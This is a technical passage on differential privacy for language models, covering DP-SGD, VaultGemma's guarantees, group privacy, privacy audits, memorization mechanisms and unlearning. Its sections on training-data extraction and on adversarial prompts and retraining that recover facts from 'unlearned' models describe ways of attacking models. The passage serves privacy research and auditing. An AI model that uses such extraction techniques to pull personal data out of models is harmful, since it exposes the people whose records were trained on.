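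Differential privacy comes close to a formal definition of learning structure without content. If a thousand employees' email addresses follow the company's rule, removing one address barely changes what a model learns about the rule. But only Anna's entry contains her phone number, so a model trained without that entry can only guess the number. Google explained when it announced *VaultGemma* that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in a single training sequence, but can generally supply one that many sequences contain.

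Like counterfactual memorization, differential privacy compares a model trained with a record to one trained without it, but it limits the difference for every record instead of measuring it for some. The guarantee doesn't stop a model from working out Anna's email address from the rule.

The limit also holds whatever anyone later does with the model, as long as they don't use the protected data again. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this property post-processing invariance. In Borkar and colleagues' experiments, later training on other text caused a model to produce addresses that it had not produced before. If a model was trained with differential privacy, later training can't raise the risk above the original limit unless the new text also contains the addresses.

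### Private gradient descent

Developers usually get this guarantee by changing how training updates the weights. Ordinary training computes a gradient, which is the direction in which to change the weights to reduce the error on a batch of examples. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, describe the private version, known as DP-SGD:

1. Draw a random batch, with each example having the same small chance of inclusion.
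2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise to every component of the sum, and divide by the batch size.
5. Update the weights with this noisy average, then start again with a new batch.

Clipping stops an unusual record from moving the weights much further than an ordinary one. The noise makes it hard to tell whether a particular record was in the batch. A program called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss over all the steps. It calculates ε from δ, the amount of noise, the number of steps and the chance that a record enters a batch. Choosing batches at random lowers the total, because an observer doesn't know which steps used Anna's record.

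VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters that Google released in September 2025, shows why structure survives this treatment. Google trained it for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch and noise of 0.614 times the clipping limit. The dataset's 13 trillion tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence enters about four batches. Take the clipping limit as one unit, and suppose that an example always pushes the weights in the same direction:

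| Source of the push | Total over training, in one direction |
|---|---|
| One sequence | At most 4 |
| Ten sequences with the same secret | At most 41 |
| Noise | About 194 |
| A pattern found in one sequence per million | Up to 52,000 |

The random noise added at different steps partly cancels, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Real gradients change direction as the model learns, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they show how the same noise can hide the effect of one record and leave a common pattern almost unchanged.

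### One copy and ten copies of a secret

The guarantee becomes concrete when the set S contains the models from which an attacker gets a secret. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, state the limit as

chance of extraction ≤ e^ε × chance of guessing without the record + δ

The attacker can try any number of prompts but must give one final answer. The chance of guessing correctly is conditional on everything else the attacker knows, including the rest of the training data. Anything the attacker can infer from other people's records therefore counts as structure.

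Take a random nine-digit secret, which one guess gets right with probability 1 in 10⁹. VaultGemma's guarantee has ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the secret occurs in one protected sequence, the limit is

7.39 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.11 × 10⁻⁹ = 7.5 × 10⁻⁹

or about 7.5 in a billion. Training on the secret can make the attacker at most 7.5 times as likely to succeed, which is still almost certain failure.

Several copies weaken the limit quickly. Let p₀ be the chance of extraction with no copies in the data, p₁ with one copy, and so on. Each added copy changes the dataset by one unit, so the guarantee applies again at every step:

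p₁ ≤ e^ε p₀ + δ

p₂ ≤ e^ε p₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) p₀ + δ(1 + e^ε)

pₖ ≤ e^(kε) p₀ + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

This is known as group privacy. For the nine-digit secret it gives:

| Separately counted copies | First term | Second term | Limit on extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 in a billion | 0.1 in a billion | 7.5 in a billion |
| 2 | 55 in a billion | 0.9 in a billion | 56 in a billion |
| 5 | 0.0022% | 0.00004% | 0.0022% |
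| 10 | 48.5% | 0.8% | 49% |

With eleven copies the formula gives more than 100%, so it no longer limits anything. For Anna's four-digit ending, it exceeds 100% with only five copies. A longer secret makes the first term smaller, but the second term doesn't depend on length and exceeds 100% by itself with 13 copies.

These figures are upper limits on how often an attacker could succeed, and the actual rate could be lower. In the rough comparison of pushes and noise, the combined push from ten copies is still well below the noise. A limit of one half means only that the mathematics no longer rules out frequent extraction.

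### VaultGemma's test and repeated passages

Google's privacy unit was a sequence of 1,024 tokens. According to *VaultGemma*, the training software combined short documents and split long ones, so a unit may hold several people's messages or only part of one file. Repeated sequences count as separate units. The training mixture could include a single document up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. For a nine-digit secret in a document that appears seven times, the limit is about 0.12%, not counting any copies on other pages.

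The researchers ran the standard extraction test for memorization on VaultGemma, prompting it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. They also counted near-copies that differed by up to 10%. VaultGemma reproduced none of the passages, while every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had reproduced some of its training text. With no successes in about a million attempts, the true rate for passages sampled this way is probably below 3 in a million.

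The test provides little evidence about text with many copies, because random sampling seldom selects the passages that a model is most likely to retain. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested 14,460 such passages, each of which appears at least five times in the Pile and has only one continuation there.

| Model | Exact completions, one attempt |
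|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% |

Diwan and colleagues didn't test comparable passages from outside the training data, so some of VaultGemma's completions may come from learned patterns. They also couldn't check how often each passage appeared in Google's training mixture. But pattern learning can't explain one of their examples, in which the model was given half of a SHA-1 hash, a string that looks random, and produced the remaining 80 bits. If every such string had appeared in only five sequences, the privacy guarantee would allow less than a 1% chance of even one success in the whole test, so the hash probably appeared in more than five.

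Differential privacy gives weaker protection to text that appears in many privacy units. This is reasonable for a software licence, since widely repeated text is usually public, but a password that a programmer copied into 30 files can also get weaker protection. The guarantee depends on how many privacy units contain the text, regardless of who owns it. Removing repeated documents and repeated values before training would help.

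### Choosing the privacy unit

A hospital can avoid much of the problem by choosing a larger unit, such as a patient's whole file instead of a single clinical note. If it protected each note with VaultGemma's values of ε and δ, a patient whose identity number appeared in 20 notes would have no useful protection for that number, because the guarantee sets no limit once there are 13 copies. If the unit is the whole file, all 20 notes count once, but the training software has to clip the patient's combined contribution.

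Google accepts that user-level protection would be better wherever data map clearly onto users, but calls the sequence a natural choice for its mixed web text. McKenna and colleagues warn that developers must choose the unit carefully. A larger unit reduces accuracy because it leaves fewer units in which to hide each person's contribution. If the hospital protects patients rather than notes, its two million notes provide only 50,000 units, one for each patient.

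Even when the privacy unit is a patient's file, some information appears in more than one unit. A patient's name may appear in her daughter's file, and one address may appear in the files of a whole household. Each additional file containing the detail counts as another copy.

The same ε also protects some secrets better than others. With ε = 2, an attacker who starts with even odds on whether a patient's file was in the training data could in principle be right 88% of the time. A value that keeps a nine-digit number safe is therefore weak protection for a cancer clinic's patient list.

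### Loss of facts and loss of patterns

Private training makes models worse, and the benchmark scores in *VaultGemma* suggest that it may damage some abilities more than others:

| Test | Score from guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 50 | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| ARC-Easy, school science | About 25 | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
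| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible ending | 25 | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA, recalling facts | About 0 | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

VaultGemma scores nine points lower on PIQA and more than 28 points lower on TriviaQA than Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy. This may mean that private training preserves general patterns better than factual content. The definition of differential privacy gives reason to expect this, because many sequences support a rule about how objects behave, while few may mention the answer to a trivia question.

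The scores only weakly support that inference. Google trained VaultGemma on the data mixture for Gemma 2, not Gemma 3, so VaultGemma and Gemma 3 differ in more than privacy. GPT-2, which was trained without differential privacy, also has a decent PIQA score and a poor TriviaQA score, so weaker models may simply lose knowledge of trivia first. The tests also use different scales. After subtracting the score expected from guessing, VaultGemma scores about a third lower than Gemma 3 on PIQA and 72% lower on TriviaQA, but it also scores 61% lower on HellaSwag, which depends much less on recalling particular facts.

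A closer comparison comes from Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They asked models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles, split the results into separate claims, and had another model check each claim against the real article. Their baselines include Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained on the same mixture as VaultGemma:

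| Share of claims supported | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 49.4% | 27.7% |
| Articles on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Older articles, chosen at random | 22.0% | 26.6% | 28.7% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma did no better on science than GPT-2 XL, which predates those articles. This is good evidence that private training reduces factual accuracy. However, Gemma 2 2B is twice VaultGemma's size, and nobody measured general patterns in the same way, so the claim that private training harms factual knowledge more than knowledge of general patterns remains an inference.

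Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on AI and science chosen because they were newer than its pretraining data. On AI topics, 32.9% of the original model's claims were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, while private fine-tuning gave 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. When the private models had failed to learn a fact, they spread probability over more possible words and wrote false statements rather than leaving the fact out, much as Kalai and Vempala's theorem predicts for a model that has learned the form of a fact but not the fact itself.

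### Rare facts and small groups

The same mechanism can harm people with unusual cases. If only ten sequences describe a disease, their combined influence on the model is as weak as that of ten copies of a password, and the training procedure has no way to favor the one worth learning. Feldman's long-tail argument raises the same concern, since a cap on memorization increases error more for small groups.

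Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact must appear before a model trained with differential privacy learns it. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes over invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional place. Without differential privacy, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and with ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts.

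The amount of data probably explains why that result seems to conflict with VaultGemma's recall of repeated passages at the much stricter ε = 2. There were only 580 examples of the invented facts per pass, so even with all of them in one batch, the noise per example would have been about 1,000 times as high as in VaultGemma's training. ε limits what a model may retain about one unit, but how much the model learns depends on how many examples the noise is spread across. The experiment is therefore a warning for a hospital with a few hundred files, but is less relevant to one with millions.

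The direct remedy is to collect more data from the affected group, though a rare disease may not have enough patients. The hospital could also train the model on public medical text first and use differential privacy only when training on patients' notes. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning left a model's existing knowledge largely intact. Their experiments tested rare facts rather than groups of people, so the hospital would still need to compare its model's errors across groups of patients.

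### Scaling laws for private training

Scaling laws predict a model's error from its size, its data and the computation spent on training. To find laws for private training, McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models, which fill in missing words. The models had from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and were trained with 18 levels of noise. The model's size, the number of training steps and the ratio of noise to batch size together predicted the error well.

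noise-batch ratio = noise added to the sum of clipped gradients ÷ batch size

VaultGemma's ratio of noise multiplier to batch size is 0.614 divided by 518,000, or about 1.2 in a million. A developer can lower the ratio with larger batches, but each record then enters training more often, so keeping ε the same requires more noise. Larger batches therefore bring diminishing returns unless the developer also collects more data or accepts a larger ε.

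For the same amount of computation, the best private models are much smaller than the best ordinary ones. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size under the scaling laws is about 100 million parameters for private training, compared with 10 billion for ordinary training. Noise is added to every weight's gradient, so a larger model receives more noise in total, while clipping limits each example's gradient to the same maximum length regardless of model size. The computation saved by using a smaller model is better used for larger batches. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter, but private training with ε between 1 and 10 typically needs 1,000 to 100,000. VaultGemma processed about 53,000 tokens per parameter, and its final error was within 1% of the value predicted by Google's version of the laws.

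Extra computation eventually brings little improvement. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues found that this happens beyond 10²⁰ operations. The best model at that point had 114 million parameters. They estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, with ε at about 10. No hospital has data from that many people, which is why privately fine-tuning an existing model is more practical than privately training one from scratch.

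The laws assume that the added noise outweighs the natural variation between batches. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) points out that this assumption may fail with the extremely large batches of private pretraining, where clipping matters more than noise. Its rules for adjusting training settings cover wider models but not deeper ones, because noise builds up from layer to layer.

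### What an audit can show

A guarantee holds only if the software follows the algorithm, so researchers audit private models by planting canaries and trying to recover them. Che and colleagues show that some canaries can't reveal a violation. If people could often guess the canary anyway, extracting it is consistent with the claimed ε. For a canary whose possible values are equally likely, a success rate of s contradicts the claim (ignoring δ) only if

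bits in the canary > 1.44 ε + log₂(1/s)

With ε = 4 and a success rate of 10%, the canary needs more than 9.1 bits. Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410M privately with this ε. Guessing from the original model's probabilities alone reproduced 32% of the canaries below the threshold and none of the 39 above it. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes 30-token canary endings, written by a language model, that average about 5 to 7 bits per token and should easily exceed such a threshold. An auditor who plants k copies of a canary must also account for group privacy, since the limit then depends on kε.

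In a separate experiment, Che and colleagues planted canaries up to eight times and varied ε from 0.05 to 16. Without differential privacy, counterfactual memorization reached 0.55 for canaries planted eight times. With it, memorization stayed at or below 0.006 in all 28 settings, and the researchers extracted nothing. Protection at the larger values of ε was far better than the guarantee required. But only eight of the settings had a limit low enough for the test to detect a violation.

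Audits can also miss secrets that a model has memorized. Che and colleagues trained ordinary models on documents that paired a secret with an unrelated trigger phrase, but left out the document the secret came from. The models produced the secret at least 98% of the time after the trigger, but never after the opening words of the omitted document. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best standard membership test found only 8% to 23% of secrets one or two tokens long. An attacker needs control over the training run to hide a secret this well. Private training would also limit this kind of leak, since its guarantee covers every prompt, but each document containing the secret would count as another copy.

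An extraction test can also miss a secret that a membership test detects. In another of their models, a membership test identified a planted secret perfectly, but greedy decoding couldn't recover it because the model had learned 256 almost equally likely versions. An audit should therefore include both kinds of test.

### How much of the protection comes from the noise

Private training usually changes more than the noise. It uses larger batches, so a model makes fewer updates in the same number of passes, and that alone can reduce retention. Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, separated these effects using artificial records modelled on a computer security team's vulnerability scans. They planted 20 canaries, such as network addresses, ten times each among 3,000 other records. Each canary competed with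 100 similar values, so exposure could range from about 1 bit for a typical guess to 6.7:

| Training | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma 1B | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.49 | 3.60 | 4.48 | 4.98 |
| Larger batches and compressed weights | 1.38 | 1.24 | 2.83 | 3.20 |
| The same with added noise, ε = 8 | 1.54 | 1.26 | 2.60 | 2.68 |
| The same with added noise, ε = 2 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 2.51 | 2.92 |

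Nearly all of the reduction in exposure came before Kapelinski and Kreutz introduced private training, which made no further significant difference. When they stopped ordinary training after about 300 updates instead of 2,400, exposure fell by about as much on average as it had with the larger batches.

This is a reason not to credit differential privacy with everything that changes in a private run, but it doesn't show that the noise is useless. Exposure for two of the models was already close to the level of guessing, so noise could barely lower it further. The models were also poor at rating the severity of vulnerabilities, which was their task, and may have retained little because they had learned little. Unlike a low exposure score, the formal guarantee also covers untried attacks, although it sets no useful limit for canaries repeated ten times.

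Clipping may also account for some of the reduction in memorization. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) notes that clipping without noise has reduced memorization in earlier language and speech models. Clipping alone gives no formal guarantee, but a developer who only wants less retention could try clipping and fewer updates first. Training with the guarantee can substantially worsen performance. In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' comparison, private training retained little but usually had the largest error on new records.

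### Measured leakage in private fine-tuning

Two models with the same ε can leak different amounts in practice. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia 1B privately in four ways and ran a strong membership inference attack. The attacker had a second model, trained in the same way on other records from the same source. These are the average AUCs with ε = 8:

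| Method | Data similar to the pretraining text | Data unlike it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapter | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| All weights | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Last layer only | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.90 | 0.63 |

Prefix tuning keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a short set of numbers that acts like an opening prompt. Marek and colleagues conclude that private data leak more when they resemble the pretraining text, even if the model has never seen them. Results for three of the methods fit that conclusion, but training only the last layer gave the opposite result. When the attacker had only the original Pythia model for comparison, the attack's average scores fell to 0.55 for similar data and 0.51 for dissimilar data, close to chance.

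The results with ε = 0.1 call for caution. If members and non-members are random selections from the same data, swapping one for the other changes two records, so a valid guarantee limits the AUC to about 0.55. Even if the attacker's second model leaked the same amount, the limit would be about 0.60. Marek and colleagues report an average of 0.64 for similar data, and 0.75 when they trained all the weights. Permitted leakage can't explain the excess, which may come from some other difference between the two groups, chance in a small test, or a fault in the private training. Any of these could also affect the comparison at ε = 8. The low-rank adapter's good results are more believable because adapters also reduced retention in ordinary fine-tuning.

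### Private fine-tuning after ordinary pretraining

*VaultGemma* argues against applying differential privacy only in fine-tuning, because the original model may already have retained personal details from the web and calling the result "private" could create a false sense of security. Marek and colleagues' measurements support the concern about retention. After private fine-tuning with most methods, Pythia 1B could usually still reproduce more than 460 of the pretraining passages they tracked. Prefix tuning with ε = 0.1 reduced the number only to about 430.

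The objection is less serious than it sounds for a hospital, because its notes were never on the web. Private fine-tuning protects the records the hospital is responsible for, while ordinary pretraining supplies the general medical knowledge that private training learns poorly. The guarantee does not cover a patient whose details also appear in the pretraining data, for example in a court filing or a leaked database. Protecting that patient as well would require a base model pretrained with differential privacy, such as VaultGemma, which would be considerably less accurate.

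Private pretraining doesn't protect notes used later in fine-tuning. When Kapelinski and Kreutz fine-tuned VaultGemma without differential privacy, it retained their canaries about as strongly as Gemma 3 did, with an exposure of 3.60 bits compared with 3.49. A hospital that fine-tunes VaultGemma on its own records still needs to do so with differential privacy if it wants a privacy guarantee for its patients.

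## Evidence from inside the model and from attempts to remove content

A hospital that has already trained a model without differential privacy can't add the guarantee afterwards. If its tests show that the model retained a patient's record, the hospital can retrain without that record, which may be expensive, or try to remove the record from the weights. Removing it works only if the model stores content separately enough from structure that an edit can delete the content and leave the structure intact.

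### Recall that depends on general language ability

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found little sign that models store memorized text separately from their general language ability. They used interchange interventions, which replace part of one model's internal computation with the corresponding part of another's to see how the output changes. Certain phrases in the prompt trigger a memorized passage, which is not stored in any single place in the model. In the lower layers, which process the text first, the representations of these phrases carry information about a few important tokens in the passage. The model fills in the rest much as it would complete any other text.

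Suppose a model recites "Anna was admitted on 3 March with chest pain". It may need stored information only for "3 March" and "chest", because its general knowledge of hospital notes supplies the other words. An edit that disabled everything that helped produce the sentence would also damage the model's ability to write other notes. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of the interventions that produced memorized tokens relied only on general language components. In their view, this explains why attempts to remove memorized text often make a model worse overall.

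The finding applies less clearly to a phone number. A model can't use general language ability to fill in random digits, so it must store all of them, which might make the digits easier to separate from structure.

Individual neurons, the small units that make up much of each layer, can also be used for several facts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented related concepts.

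### How memorized passages form and fade

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied how training builds up and erodes memorized text. They split each change in a passage's error into contributions from different parts of the training data:

change in error = −(sensitivity × size of update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how strongly the passage's error reacts to changes in the weights. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when an update reduces the error. The researchers compared 64 memorized passages with 64 others, using Prashanth and colleagues' division between text with more than five copies and rarer text. These are the results for Pythia-1B:

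| Passages | Alignment with updates from the passage itself | Effect of other training data |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized, more than five copies | 0.3 to 0.4 | Works against the passage for most of training |
| Memorized, up to five copies | About 0.25 | Close to none |
| Not memorized | About 0.18 | Close to none |

Training on other data keeps weakening the model's memory of widely copied passages, so the model retains them only if they keep appearing. This fits the *Hubble* experiments, in which models forgot repeated text once it stopped appearing. Rarer memorized passages seem to depend on directions in the weights that other data barely affect. If so, a rare record that a model retains may be more persistent than a common one. The evidence is limited because the researchers simulated training updates at saved stages of training and counted only exact copies, so near-copies may have reinforced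 some of the passages counted as rare.

Eichin and colleagues then ranked the model's parameters by how much they had contributed to memorization. Setting the highest-ranked ones to zero, at most about 20,000 out of a billion, stopped Pythia-1B from reproducing the memorized passages. Its error on the other passages rose only slightly. In models with up to a billion parameters, switching off a single attention head, one of the units that carry information between tokens, also stopped them from reproducing memorized passages.

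This seems to contradict Huang, Yang and Potts, but an edit can block recall without erasing the memorized content. If dozens of unrelated passages depend on one attention head, the head is more likely to help retrieve them than to store them all. Its role would then be similar to that of the recall circuit that forms while a model learns about invented people. The researchers didn't test whether further training could restore the passages.

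### Attention patterns in guessed and recalled text

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, found signs that models produce predictable and unpredictable memorized text in different ways. They trained small image-recognition networks to classify passages from maps of attention in three Pythia models. The networks distinguished three groups well:

| Group | Where the distinctive attention appears |
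|---|---|
| Guessed: the prompt largely determines the continuation | Lower layers, often between repeated phrases |
| Recalled: memorized text that the prompt doesn't determine | Last layers, between a token and the few before it |
| Not memorized | Middle layers |

The F1 score for the hardest group to classify was 89%, compared with 65% with Prashanth and colleagues' four categories. Memorized passages with few copies had no distinctive pattern. Dentan and colleagues suggest that many of these passages have near-copies or follow templates.

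Guessed text corresponds roughly to structure and recalled text to content, so attention patterns might help an auditor tell structure from content. However, the study shows only that the patterns differ between guessed and recalled text, because the researchers didn't switch off any attention to see whether recall stopped.

They also suggest that earlier work linked memorization to the lower layers because its samples contained a lot of code, which is easy to guess. That can't fully explain Eichin and colleagues' results, since they excluded code and repetitive text and still found the lower layers most involved. The two studies may be observing different steps, where the lower layers trigger memorized text and the last ones fill in the words.

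### Removing weight directions with low curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, suppressed memorized text without first listing the passages to remove. They used curvature, which measures how sharply a model's error rises as its weights move in a given direction.

Suppose that moving the weights in one direction scrambles Anna's phone number, while moving them in another scrambles the format of every number. Along the first direction, the loss might have a curvature of 100 for Anna's entry and zero for 999 others, an average of 0.1. Along the second, it might have a curvature of 1 for every entry, an average of 1. Directions with low average curvature should therefore hold more content, and those with high average curvature more structure.

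To estimate the averages, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo 2 7B. They split each weight matrix into components, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output:

average curvature ≈ strength of the error gradients in the output direction × strength of the signals in the input direction

In three layers, they kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and removed the rest.

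| Ability | Score after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Answering from a text in the prompt | 93% to 99% |
| Recalling facts | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3% to 16% |

The curvature edit reduced exact recitation from 99.9% to 3.4% for training passages and to 16.1% for a separate set of historical quotations. Another method, which learns from examples of the text to be forgotten, reduced recitation of the quotations only to 60%. But the curvature edit also made ordinary text harder to predict, by about 0.26 bits per token.

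This edit doesn't cleanly separate structure from content, because it also damages arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model set out every step correctly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The rules of addition are structure, but the model seems to apply them using narrowly specialized weights. Accuracy barely fell on common facts, such as countries' largest cities, but fell by 78% on companies' chief executives. The edit therefore separates widely used information from rarely used information. If a hospital tried it, the model might lose knowledge of rare diseases along with patients' phone numbers.

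Curvature may not be essential either. Removing the smallest components of certain weight matrices worked almost as well on the 7-billion-parameter model, though less well on a smaller one.

The researchers got a cleaner result with an image classifier that had memorized random labels for some of its training images. The edit reduced the share of these images given their memorized label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share given their true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images also rose. The classifier could use the structure it had learned to find the true label once the memorized one no longer overrode it. A phone number can't be inferred from structure, so a model that loses it can only guess or abstain.

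### Neurons reserved for repeated text

Keeping content separate during training may be easier than finding it afterwards. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a way to train designated neurons to store repeated text. Each training sequence activates its own fixed set of these neurons, along with the ordinary neurons that all sequences share. Other sequences update that set less often than the shared neurons, so what the set stores about a repeated sequence tends to survive. A developer can remove the designated neurons after training.

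In tests on simple stories, this method left high error on repeated sequences, while a normally trained model predicted them almost perfectly. The result held across a range of model sizes. The effect was weaker when each sequence activated too many of the designated neurons, possibly because sequences then overwrote one another's information.

The method also depends on recognizing repetition. It isolated memorized text less well when half the repetitions were mislabeled and so activated a different selection of neurons. If Anna's number appears in a hundred different emails, each would activate a different selection, and the number might be stored in the ordinary neurons. The hospital could assign neurons by patient instead of by document, but the experiments tested repeated sequences, not different notes about the same person.

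### Edits aimed at personal details

Another approach changes a trained model's response to particular prompts. In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) found email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses that GPT-J and two GPT-Neo models reproduced, and edited the weights so that the same prompts would produce a dummy value, such as mail@domain.com.

The method treats part of each layer as a table that links an input, called a key, to an output, called a value. The change to that part's weights is

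Δ = (V* − V₀*) K*ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K*K*ᵀ)⁻¹

K* contains the keys for the prompts that reveal personal details. V₀* contains their current values, and V* contains the values that would lead to the dummy. K₀ contains keys from ordinary Wikipedia text, which the formula includes to limit changes to the model's other outputs. The researchers spread the edit across all layers according to how much each contributes to the original answer.

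GPT-J gave 2,179 correct answers across three prompt lengths before the edit, according to the detailed results (the paper's summary gives 2,655). After a single edit covering all three types of detail, it gave 5. Its scores on standard language tests barely changed, but those tests don't measure whether the model could still write a realistic phone number, which matters if the aim is to preserve structure.

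An edit can appear to remove content that the model still holds. GRACE, one of the methods Ruzzetti and colleagues compared with their own, reduced the number of email addresses that GPT-J revealed from 537 to 7 with the 200-token prompts used for the edit. With 50-token prompts, the number fell only from 353 to 313. The edit had changed the model's response to certain prompts, but the model still held most of the addresses. Ruzzetti and colleagues' own method worked with shorter prompts too, but they didn't test whether retraining could bring the details back.

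### Recovery after unlearning

Unlearning methods, most of which use fine-tuning, aim to make a model behave as if it had never trained on selected data. Making the unwanted answer as improbable as possible is a different goal, and it can still reveal the answer. Suppose unlearning reduces the probability of Anna's number from 1/2 to 1/1,000,000, while other endings stay near 1/10,000. Someone who asks for the number is unlikely to get it, but anyone who can see the probabilities can identify it as the least likely ending.

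Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a test of whether changed questions and strategic prompts could recover supposedly forgotten facts. Researchers from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst used TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts about fictional authors. 何 (2026), in *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成*, reports that the attacks succeeded in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts against four unlearning methods based on fine-tuning, compared with 87.5% against a model with no unlearning.

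The best of these methods removed only about a sixth of what the attacks could recover, assuming that a model that had never seen the facts would score zero. The share rises to nearly a third if such a model could guess 40% of the answers. Attempts to recover the facts in seven languages other than English succeeded in only 33 of 1,116 tests, but the model may never have been able to answer well in those languages.

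A recovery test can also teach a model the knowledge it is supposed to detect. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that many tests add information to the model, which makes it hard to tell what was there before. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger addressed this problem by retraining unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then testing them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

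However, the result was different for one of their four datasets, which paired names with random birthdays. According to a correction in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, retraining could not recover the birthdays once an error in the dataset was fixed. Random birthdays resemble phone numbers more than general knowledge does, so this suggests that unlearning can sometimes remove arbitrary content, although a stronger attack might still recover it. Also according to the correction, facts added by fine-tuning may be a poor guide to unlearning in general, a caveat that applies to the TOFU results too.

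The evidence that unlearning hides information is stronger for knowledge that many documents share. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide that knowledge. 新智元 reports that 14 of 23 such models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. The test compared the probabilities of the full answers instead of asking the models to choose a letter.

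Even retraining on unrelated material can restore answers that unlearning had removed. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, fine-tuning on mathematics problems raised scores on hazardous-knowledge questions for five of six unlearning methods. But only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers appeared genuine, since the others came with contradictory reasoning or garbled text.

Each kind of recovery test has its own source of false positives:

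| Test | Why a correct answer might not show retention |
|---|---|
| New prompts | The prompt may give away part of the answer |
| Retraining on the removed facts | The retraining may teach the answer again |
| Retraining on other removed facts | The model may infer the answer from them |
| Retraining on unrelated text | The model may have become better at the test in general |
| Comparing answer probabilities | The correct answer may be easy to guess |

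Running the same test on a model that never trained on the facts would help rule out all of these. Suppose the hospital removes 100 patients' records from the model. It could retrain a copy on 50 of the patients' identity numbers, give the same retraining to a model that never saw any of the 100 records, and compare the probabilities that the two models give the other 50 numbers. If the copy gives them higher probabilities, the removal failed. If it doesn't, only this one attack has failed, and the hospital would still need to retrain from a version that never saw the records to be sure their content is gone.

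## Sensitive data in alignment training

Developers use alignment training to make a model follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and act as they intend. The data comes from users, paid annotators, the developers' own experts and records of earlier models' misbehaviour. A hospital wants its model to learn the structure of its notes without retaining any patient's details, but in alignment data the structure can be as sensitive as the content.

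### Which part of the data is sensitive

| Data | Sensitive content | Sensitive structure |
|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations | Names, credentials, details of health and work | Usually little, since the model should learn what typical requests look like |
| Human preference labels | One person's choices, and private details in the prompts and answers | Usually none, since the model should learn the preferences people share |
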